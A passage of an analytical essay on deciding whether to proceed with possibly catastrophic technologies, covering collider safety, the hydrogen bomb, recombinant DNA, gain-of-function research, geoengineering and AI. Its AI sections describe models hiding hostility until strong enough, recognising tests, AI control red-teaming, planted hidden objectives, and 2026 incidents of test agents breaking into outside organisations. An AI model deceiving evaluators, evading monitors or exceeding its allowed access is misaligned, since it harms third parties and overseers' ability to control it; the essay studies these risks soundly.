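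The chance that the argument is wrong is also hard to estimate. Ord and his co-authors looked at how often journals retract scientific papers, but this probably underestimates it, because many mistakes go unnoticed. A better estimate would need another argument, which might also be wrong.

The formula therefore can't supply a reliable estimate of the risk, but it does show that "one in a billion" is not believable without reasons to think the danger was small in the first place. It also doesn't always count against developing the technology. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the break-even probability is about 0.1 per cent, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 is far below that.

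Adding a second argument usually helps more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. If disaster has a 1 per cent chance when the arguments fail, the second argument cuts the total risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100 million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that both arguments rest on the same mistaken theory, the total risk is about 1 in a million. A second argument therefore helps most when it depends as little as possible on the same physics as the first.

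### Nature's own trials

Physicists found a similar argument when they had to defend their particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched, or a change in empty space that would spread at almost the speed of light.

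Theory gave strong reasons to think that none of this would happen. But a collider is meant to explore physics that nobody fully understands, so the theory might be wrong. Physicists therefore looked for evidence from similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. They have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying either.

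Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and two colleagues used the Moon as evidence in their 1999 safety review for RHIC. The Moon has no atmosphere to absorb heavy cosmic rays, so they strike its rock directly, in collisions similar to RHIC's. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered collisions in deep space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would fall into stars and blow them up, and astronomers would see far more exploding stars than they do. Dar and his colleagues concluded that the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC was below one in 50 million.

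The physicist Adrian Kent (2004) found this limit much less reassuring than it sounds. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, he multiplied it by the world's population of about 6 billion to get an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. The same calculation with the most cautious limit from Busza and his colleagues gives up to 60,000. Regulators would not normally approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that to match the usual standards for radiation, the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

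Kent was criticizing the claim that the cosmic-ray limits were reassuring by themselves. An upper limit of one in 50 million does not mean that the risk is one in 50 million, just as a drug that has harmed none of 300 trial patients need not have a 1 per cent chance of harming the next one. Busza and his colleagues were confident mainly because of theory. But people who rely on theory can't also claim that the cosmic-ray evidence makes theory unnecessary.

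The cosmic-ray argument has another weakness. When a fast cosmic ray hits something at rest, whatever they create keeps moving fast. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some of what they create may be almost stationary. If a cosmic ray made a tiny, electrically neutral black hole, it might pass harmlessly through the Earth. One made in a collider might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it, so the Earth's survival under cosmic rays would be poor evidence that the collider is safe.

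Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this problem in 2008, shortly before the opening of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. They assumed that, contrary to the usual theory, tiny black holes would not evaporate. In some versions of the physics, such a black hole would grow too slowly to have any noticeable effect on the Earth before the Sun died. In the others it would grow faster, but cosmic rays would also make black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop a fast black hole, which would then destroy them from the inside. Astronomers have observed such stars that are far older than they could be if this happened.

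This is a particularly good safety argument because it holds even if the theory of evaporation is wrong. A catastrophe would require physicists to be wrong about evaporation and also about either how black holes grow or what happens in dense stars. Getting from the review of RHIC to this argument took nine years and a good deal of criticism, which suggests that physicists should start on such questions well before a machine is ready.

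### Only survivors can look back

Even if natural collisions matched the collider's exactly, the Earth's survival would be weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that life's long survival is. People would find their planet intact whether it had been safe or just lucky.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) found a way around this in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They looked at when the Earth formed instead of how long it has survived. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, or the space around them, few places would last long enough for a late planet to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. If the average wait for a catastrophe were 100 million years, a place would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving an extra billion years. But the Earth formed nearly 2 billion years after the average rocky planet. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom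 calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

Nature also produces many more high-energy collisions than colliders do. Tegmark and Bostrom took this into account and put the risk from a collider below about one in a trillion a year. Their estimate depends on a model of when planets form and assumes that natural collisions are similar to those in colliders, so it needs the same allowance as any other estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

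Evidence from white dwarfs avoids the problem for black holes, because astronomers would still be here to notice if a black hole destroyed a distant star. The correction is essential for a change in empty space that spread at almost the speed of light, because nobody would see anything before it arrived.

Few other technologies have trials like these. Volcanic eruptions are a partial trial of stratospheric geoengineering. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Scientists learned a lot about the cooling, but very little about what would happen if people sustained it for fifty years and then stopped. There is no natural trial of an artificial intelligence that can design its own successor.

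### Rehearsals

When there is no calculation or natural trial to rely on, people can still test a small version of a technology or one of its parts. The scientists at Los Alamos did both before Trinity. They trusted theory about the atmosphere, but Bainbridge writes that only an actual explosion could settle many questions about whether the bomb would work.

In May 1945, Manhattan Project scientists detonated about 100 tons of TNT threaded with tubes of radioactive liquid to see how an atomic bomb might spread fallout. The explosion threw about 98 per cent of the radioactive material into the sky, much more than they had predicted. Louis Hempelmann, who was in charge of radiation safety, thought it very unlikely that any of it would reach the ground. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that nobody outside the area the project controlled would be measurably exposed to radiation.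 The Trinity bomb, which was much larger than the TNT charge, dropped fallout on ranches well beyond the test site.

The rehearsal helped them calibrate their instruments, but its result was misleading because the bomb was 200 times as powerful as the 100 tons of TNT, made a far hotter cloud and sucked up soil from the desert. They kept an evacuation force of 144 soldiers ready in case they were wrong.

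A trial of a single part can also be hard to interpret. Two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz set off a copy of the bomb without its plutonium, to check that the explosives would squeeze the core evenly. The measurements seemed to show that the real bomb would fail. Bethe spent the night checking the analysis and found that even a perfect implosion would have given the same readings, so the experiment gave no evidence about whether the bomb would work. A partial trial is useful for judging danger only if a dangerous technology would produce a different result from a safe one.

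### Evidence from weaker AI systems

In a 2026 comment accompanying the petition "Pacing the Frontier", Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to build advanced AI with the decision to hold the Trinity test. He feared that rival countries would take terrible risks, as he thought the Manhattan Project had done by going ahead despite fears of igniting the atmosphere. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a forum post, objects that physicists had settled whether the atmosphere could ignite before the test. If so, the comparison makes AI look worse, because the physicists could assess the danger from a few properties of nitrogen, and nobody has found an equally short list for AI.

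Developers instead rely mostly on tests of the systems they already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this evidence will not carry over to the first AI that could defeat its engineers. Engineers can study weaker AIs, but their methods have to work on that one, because if they fail, nobody will get to try again.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the book's argument into four claims. (This is Stephen Barrett, not the economist Scott Barrett.) All four have to be true:

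- Current methods can produce a superintelligence.
- An AI made with these methods will not be aligned with human survival.
- Such an AI could escape control and overpower humanity.
- The first lethal failure is final, and there will be no usable warning before it.

The chance that all four claims are true is about 41 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, and 0.16 per cent if each has a 20 per cent chance. Even 0.16 per cent is above the break-even probability if the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, so a critic needs to do more than find each claim somewhat doubtful.

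Experimental work gives some support to the worry that evidence may not carry over. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Langosco and others, who trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. Because the AI had played well throughout training, nobody could have known from its score that it had learned the wrong goal. Barrett and colleagues note that this happened in a narrow system, and that researchers disagree about whether the result applies to large language models.

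One reply is that AI will probably improve gradually, so the first system able to defeat its makers may be only slightly more capable than the one before it, which they will have studied closely. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, points out that the claim that people will get only one chance depends heavily on a sudden jump in ability. If progress is gradual, they may get many chances to find and fix the same faults in weaker systems.

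Yudkowsky and Soares make a good argument that a small change in ability can bring a large change in behaviour. A hostile AI that is too weak to win has a strong reason to behave well, because its makers would retrain it or switch it off if it didn't. Once it can win, that reason disappears, so its behaviour may change suddenly even though its abilities have grown smoothly.

But this requires the weaker systems to hide their hostility almost perfectly. If a hostile system gave itself away in 1 per cent of tests, 300 independent tests would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. Early systems are likely to be bad at deception, so developers have a fair chance of catching some. This is perhaps the strongest reason to expect evidence from weaker systems to be useful, although it depends on developers not simply training away the behaviour they can see.

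Another reply is that developers can test their safeguards without knowing an AI's goals. In research on "AI control", an attacking team tries to make an AI cause harm without being caught, while another team tries to stop it. If the attackers keep failing, the safeguards may hold even against a hostile AI. This is much closer to an ordinary engineering test, but it works only as long as the attackers are at least as resourceful as the AI, which becomes harder to guarantee as AI improves.

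Researchers can also plant faults deliberately and practise finding them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, did not. The experiment is encouraging because the teams did not know what they were looking for, but a fault that arises by itself might still be harder to find than a planted one.

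### Models that recognise tests

A test of an AI is less useful if the AI can tell that it is a test. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed leading language models records of conversations and tasks, and asked which came from tests. The models did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Models have become much more capable since then.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. A safe model always passes the test, while a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test:

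| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

More tests help a great deal if the model has to recognise each one separately. If it has a 50 per cent chance of recognising each test, passing ten lowers the danger to about 0.01 per cent. But if the tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, such as oddly tidy instructions or invented company names, the other nine may add no information to the first.

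A model that recognises a test is not necessarily dangerous, since an honest person may also notice that they are being tested. Developers can check whether recognition changes a model's behaviour by making tests more realistic or by suppressing the internal signals that seem to go with recognition. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in one of its models in 2025, the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases, so its good behaviour in the original tests had depended partly on recognising them.

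### When the test got out

A more basic problem is that testing an AI can itself do harm, as the 2026 incidents showed. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly. Both companies later paused some of their work.

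Such a test had seemed harmless on the assumption that the software and the people who configured it would keep the system sealed in, and this assumption failed. The calculation should include the chance of such a failure, just as it should include the chance that a physicist has left out a reaction. This chance matters more as models improve, because a test of hacking skill also tests whether the model can break out.

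The incidents count partly against Yudkowsky and Soares. People discovered the break-ins, survived them and changed their methods, so weaker systems can provide a warning. But the incidents also support the book's main worry, since a much more capable system might have done far worse the first time its environment turned out not to be sealed. Testing such a system would expose people to the very danger being tested for, as would detonating a bomb to find out whether it would ignite the air.

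### What a safety case can show

A developer who has calculations, partial trials and safeguards still has to argue that together they justify proceeding. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies and governments have begun to adopt the method.

Barrett and colleagues worked through the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI to write some of their software. The danger is that the AI might secretly write harmful code. They noticed that if a model can deliberately do badly in tests of its ability, nobody can measure the error in any claim about what it can't do. They therefore relied on safeguards that don't depend on those tests. Reviewers check the code the AI actually writes, and physical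 barriers protect people from the robot however capable the AI is.

A safety case can therefore replace an untestable question with several that people can test. For example, engineers can test whether a barrier stops a robot arm even if nobody can establish whether the AI is trustworthy. The case also has to be limited to a stated use, so that approval for the AI to write code for one robot does not extend to writing code for a power station.

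It is much weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has listed. RobotCorp could stop using the AI after discovering a fault, but robots it had already sold might be running faulty code, and Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether checking and recalling them would work on a large scale. The case as a whole can also be wrong. Suppose the estimated chance of serious harm is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the case is mistaken and a 10 per cent chance of serious harm if it is. The total chance of serious harm is then about 1 in 900.

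Barrett and colleagues are also worried that people will approve safety cases they don't understand. A good case used to show that its writers knew the system well, but companies are now in a hurry and can ask an AI to write a convincing document. They suggest testing the decision-maker. An expert might plant mistakes in the case and see whether she finds them, or make six hidden changes to the system and ask her to predict the effects. They have not yet tried these tests on anyone. In their own exercise, they recorded that one decision depended on a figure of 1 in 10,000, and that the decision-maker did not understand at all how it was derived. Their rule was that she should learn how, have good grounds for relying on someone who did understand it, or not decide.

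The method is much harder to use for a superintelligence, because nobody can describe a machine that doesn't exist, or everywhere people might use it, the way RobotCorp can describe its robot, factory and workers. Barrett and colleagues think a safety case for a superintelligence would have to rest mostly on theory, with few direct measurements. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were in a similar position in 1946, but they had a well-tested theory of nuclei and could name the reaction they feared.

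## How such decisions have been settled

Edward Teller, who had helped calculate that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air, also wanted to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1949 the United States government had to decide whether to develop it, and within four months concluded that it had to. In 1974, biologists concerned about the dangers of recombinant DNA agreed to stop some of their experiments, and nearly all of them seem to have complied.

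### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within two weeks of the test's public announcement, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would get its energy from fusing light nuclei, and people expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, what to do.

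Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met at the end of October 1949, and none supported the proposal to develop the hydrogen bomb. They estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But they thought only a full test could show whether a design would work. Once one did, engineers could make the explosion larger just by adding cheap fuel.

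Six of the eight wanted an unconditional promise never to build the bomb. They were alarmed by what the radioactivity from even a few such bombs might do to the whole world, and they thought humanity would be better off not knowing that the weapon was possible. Even a test that hurt nobody would therefore be dangerous, because every other government would learn from a success that the bomb could be built.

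The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. The need for a full test made the bomb harder to develop, and they thought it would also allow a pledge to work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect the test from a distance.

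President Truman asked three officials for advice: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Commission and opposed the bomb. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Acheson tried and failed to understand why American restraint would lead the Soviet Union to hold back too, and Oppenheimer and his ally James Conant never gave solid reasons for this hope.

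The three men met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to one account, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when they all nodded, he said there was no choice. In a blunter version, published by Oxford University Press, he had already decided and asked what they were waiting for. Both could be true, since he had told Acheson's office twelve days earlier that the military's case for going ahead made sense.

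Truman's question covers only one of the three premises of the argument that someone else will build it. He also needed to know whether building the hydrogen bomb would make the United States safer, and whether an American offer could change what the Soviet Union did. The essay argues that he could have proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have required no inspections on Soviet soil, but nobody presented this option to him. Few people could have suggested it because the debate was so secret. Even George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the subject, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

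Officials also found it hard to separate learning about the bomb from committing to it. Acheson wanted to find out whether it was feasible but recognized that a successful test would quickly lead to production. A document quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) raised the question of whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the more basic decisions. The programme did prejudge them, and the United States tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952, although a State Department panel under Oppenheimer had urged the government not to.

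### What the Soviet records show

Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. As early as 1945, Soviet physicists had suggested using atomic bombs to fuse light nuclei, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* recounts that in June 1948 the Soviet government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, to the problem.

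Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that Soviet leaders received detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1948, took it as proof of an intensive American effort, and strengthened their own. In fact, the Americans were then giving the bomb fairly low priority. Each country was therefore responding in part to a rival programme that it had imagined or exaggerated, much as the Manhattan Project had responded to Germany's.

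Truman's announcement sped up Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that a Soviet committee discussed the bomb within four days of the announcement, and that by the end of February 1950 the government had ordered a one-megaton device. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity. If so, an unconditional American promise of restraint would have changed little in Moscow. A test ban might still have worked, because each side could have checked that the other was complying.

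The physicist Herbert York tried to determine in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* whether American restraint would have been dangerous. He worked out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway.

| | First large Soviet hydrogen bomb | First large American hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1955 | November 1952 |
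| **York's worst plausible case** | November 1955 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
| **York's most probable case** | 1957 or 1958 | Well before the Soviet one |

In both of York's cases, a smaller Soviet bomb tested in August 1953 would have alerted the United States, which would then have started its own crash programme. He thought that even in the worst case, a few months' difference would not have mattered, because building a large number of bombs takes years. The United States also had many atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design that it tested in 1952.

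York's most probable case assumes that the American tests helped the Soviet scientists by showing them that a much better design existed. Soviet records partly support this. According to Goncharov, in November 1953 the government ordered a larger version of its existing design, which proved a dead end. News of the American Castle Bravo test in March 1954 convinced the physicists that a better design existed, and within about a month they found it. However, Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* argues that the Soviet physicists learned much more from their 1953 bomb than American scientists realized. They might have found the better design fairly soon without the American tests.

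York thought restraint had well below an even chance of leading to a lasting agreement, but that the benefit would have justified a small risk. If the chance was 10 per cent, restraint had the higher expected value as long as the gain from an agreement was more than nine times the loss from a failed attempt. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical argument but not his political conclusion, because any president who held back would have suffered terrible political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to pull ahead. That damage might have made restraint much worse for Truman than for the country.

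### Recombinant DNA

The pause in genetic engineering began with one scientist, Paul Berg. In the early 1970s, he was joining DNA from different organisms, including a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli* and from there into people. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

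Berg's decision to give up his experiment did not stop other researchers. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and other laboratories began asking for the materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Berg was shocked that some of them planned the kind of experiment he had given up.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

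The request was narrow, and the pause was to last only until the hazards had been better assessed or good methods of containment developed. The request also included a call for an international meeting early the next year, so nobody had to give up an experiment indefinitely. The National Library of Medicine writes that scientists universally observed the pause. This can be true only of open research, since the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme in the same decade and later used genetic engineering in it.

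About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Most of them chose to allow experiments under strict rules, rather than ban them all or return to unrestricted research. The National Institutes of Health issued the rules in 1976. The rules required more containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and exit showers. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so a small spill might still leave about ten survivors, which is a good reason to use physical containment as well.

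The rules allowed for changes as scientists gained experience. Within a few years, scientists found the dangers to be minimal, and in 1979 the NIH began to relax the restrictions substantially. Legislators proposed various laws, but none passed at the federal level. The NIH could influence most researchers without a law because it funded the vast majority of their projects.

People could support this pause without accepting the doomsday argument that Stich criticized. A short delay did little harm, so even a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic could justify it. In 1974, scientists did not yet know that the danger was much smaller than some had feared.

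### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Researchers could not ethically test whether the altered virus would spread between people. Supporters of this kind of work, often called gain-of-function research, hoped it would help them recognize dangerous mutations in nature, while critics feared that a virus would escape and start a pandemic.

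Flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in January 2012, which lasted about a year. After several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some of this research in October 2014. It lifted that restriction in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous projects. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days but missed the deadline.

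The experts disagreed widely about the danger. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing such work would cause a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year. Fouchier replied with a calculation implying less than one such event in 33 billion years. That figure is not believable as an overall estimate of the risk, however good the laboratory, because the calculation itself could be wrong. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong and the true risk is one in 10,000 a year, the overall risk is about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

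Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, flu researchers have not come to agree that the work is safe. Few people have changed sides, and the unresolved dispute about whether a laboratory accident caused the covid-19 pandemic has made the argument more political. The pauses gave officials time to write rules but produced little evidence about how often a dangerous virus would escape.

### Particles in the stratosphere

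Geoengineering is one of three cases in a study by the research group AI Impacts, which looked for technologies that people did not pursue despite a strong incentive. Korzekwa (2023) summarizes his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's work in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. These numbers are rough, but even a much smaller gain would be tempting.

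For years, most climate scientists avoided the subject of deliberately cooling the planet. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected among them, published a paper on doing so with particles, and within two years the number of papers on such methods had risen more than twentyfold. One influential scientist did much to make the research acceptable, which suggests that others had held back more out of concern for their reputations than because of the law.

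Outdoor experiments remained much harder to carry out than studies on paper. Researchers at Harvard planned an experiment, SCoPEx, that would release less than two kilograms of particles from a balloon to see how they behaved. They wanted to begin in 2021 with a test flight in northern Sweden that would release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

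Two kilograms of particles could not have caused a sudden warming or changed the climate. The opponents worried mainly about where the research might lead, but they also stopped a harmless partial trial. Korzekwa thinks such opposition is partly why there is so little evidence about safety.

Harvard's decision did not bind anyone else. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government then announced a ban on such experiments. Another company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles. A university that cares about its reputation is fairly easy to stop, but if only universities hold back, those who continue may be less careful or less open about what they find.

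### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and known life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by their shape, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might not be able to attack it. The scientists feared that it could infect people, animals and plants, and spread without limit.

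Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the 2024 paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that doing so would take at least a decade. Some of the scientists who wrote it had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal. The paper recommended that nobody try to create one, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. Researchers could study the danger with ordinary cells and individual mirror molecules, but a full trial would require making the organism.

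Refraining from making mirror cells has been easy so far, because chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living cell. These molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which earlier steps should also be off limits. A mirror ribosome, for example, would help drug developers by making mirror proteins, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. The agreement will be much harder to keep if people have to give up something valuable.

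### Messages that nobody can recall

No institution decides whether humanity should send messages to extraterrestrials. Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can send one, and people have sent several since the Arecibo message, mostly to stars much closer than its target. Baum reports an argument for sending no high-power messages until people understand the risks better, which he notes is controversial. In 2015, a group of scientists and others called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. Two years later, the organization METI International sent a message to a star about 12 light years away.

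A reply to that message could arrive in the early 2040s, so people may not have to wait 50,000 years for an answer. If no reply comes, they will still not know whether the message was safe, because there may have been nobody there to receive it. The known benefits of sending messages are small, and Baum credits the Arecibo message with only modest educational value if nobody answers. People have sent messages anyway, although nobody has shown that doing so is safe and nobody had the authority to stop them.

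### Artificial intelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no government imposed a pause, and the leading companies carried on training.

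Companies paused some of their work in 2026 after AI systems broke out of their tests. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week halt to part of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after another incident. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

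The 2023 letter asked competing companies to stop because of a danger that nobody had yet seen. In 2026, each company stopped after its own systems had done something alarming, and chose for itself how long to wait. Stopping this way is easier because the evidence is more convincing and the company can fix a particular fault before starting again, but it works only if people can survive the incident that serves as the warning.

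Competition still limits how far one company will go alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match that commitment, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. As of early October 2026, the companies have not agreed on a common pace.

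### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | What they did | What people have learned since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Truman, after a secret debate | Proceeded | The Soviet Union was already working on it, but waiting would probably not have been disastrous |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then the NIH | Paused, then proceeded under strict rules | The dangers were minimal |
| Gain-of-function research | Flu researchers, then the US government | Paused several times | Experts still disagree about the danger |
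| Stratospheric particles | Harvard, under pressure from opponents | Cancelled an experiment, while private companies went ahead | Very little about safety |
| Mirror life | Scientists in the field | Have refrained so far | Nobody has come close to making it |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | Whoever had a transmitter | Sent several | No reply has come |
| AI | Competing companies | Proceeded, with short pauses | Some systems have escaped their tests, but the largest dangers remain uncertain |

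In most of these cases, the people who could use the technology also made the decision, while most of the people it might harm had no say. Truman was accountable to American voters, but they did not know about the debate until it was almost over. Asilomar was more open, and lawyers took part and 16 journalists attended. Most participants, though, were scientists who wanted to continue their research.

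### Two technologies held back for other reasons

The other cases in the AI Impacts study are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Neither poses much danger that can't be tested in advance, but both show how people can hold back a very valuable technology.

Italy banned nuclear power, while the United States regulated it so heavily that, by Korzekwa's account, building a plant became ten times as expensive. Until about 1970, plants had become cheaper each time their number doubled. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The high cost discouraged construction even where it was legal. Restraint can therefore become easier to maintain if a technology improves mainly through use.

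Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people, might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers ran none for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Medical ethics boards have long been wary of infecting healthy people, and a drug company that ignored them would have risked its whole business.

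Korzekwa also thinks regulators have a strong personal reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Such a regulator counts L in the payoff table but largely ignores B. This makes restraint more reliable, but it can lead the regulator to ban a technology that is well worth the risk.

The study has serious limits, most of which Korzekwa acknowledges. He says he writes more confidently than he feels. His biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to develop these technologies, because most of the benefits would have gone to society at large rather than to the developer. A company that could have earned $1 trillion from geoengineering might have been much harder to stop. Korzekwa also deliberately chose technologies that people held back, so the study can't show how often similar opposition fails.

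Restraint also has to be much more complete when one mistake could be catastrophic. If a campaign against nuclear power prevents nine out of ten plants, it prevents roughly nine tenths of the waste. But if a single machine could destroy civilization, stopping 90% of the countries that might build one would not be enough. Korzekwa makes a similar point about AI, where a single powerful system might endanger the whole world.

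### What makes restraint more likely

**Rivalry** is the most obvious obstacle to a pause, but some rivals are much easier to stop than others. Biologists in 1974 agreed to wait even though they were competing to publish discoveries. A biologist who came second might lose a prize, whereas Truman's advisers feared that a country without the hydrogen bomb would be at the mercy of an enemy that had one. The biologists could also be reasonably confident that others would wait, because an experiment was worth little to a scientist who could not publish it.

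The total **cost** of forgoing a technology seems to matter less than who would bear it. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars, but no company or government could keep most of the gains, and nobody has used it on a large scale. AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn enormous profits from their models. Messages to extraterrestrials are an exception. People have sent them even though they would have lost almost nothing by refraining. A small group of enthusiasts may be enough to go ahead if nobody has a strong reason to stop them.

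**Professional norms** work well when a technology is new and only a few specialists can develop it. They depend on one another for jobs, funding and publication, so they have much to lose by ignoring their colleagues. Norms have much less influence on outsiders, as Make Sunsets showed, and on governments that work in secret. Korzekwa considers Soviet research on biological weapons the best example of this. He also doubts that AI researchers could now make their subject taboo, because so many people have built careers in it.

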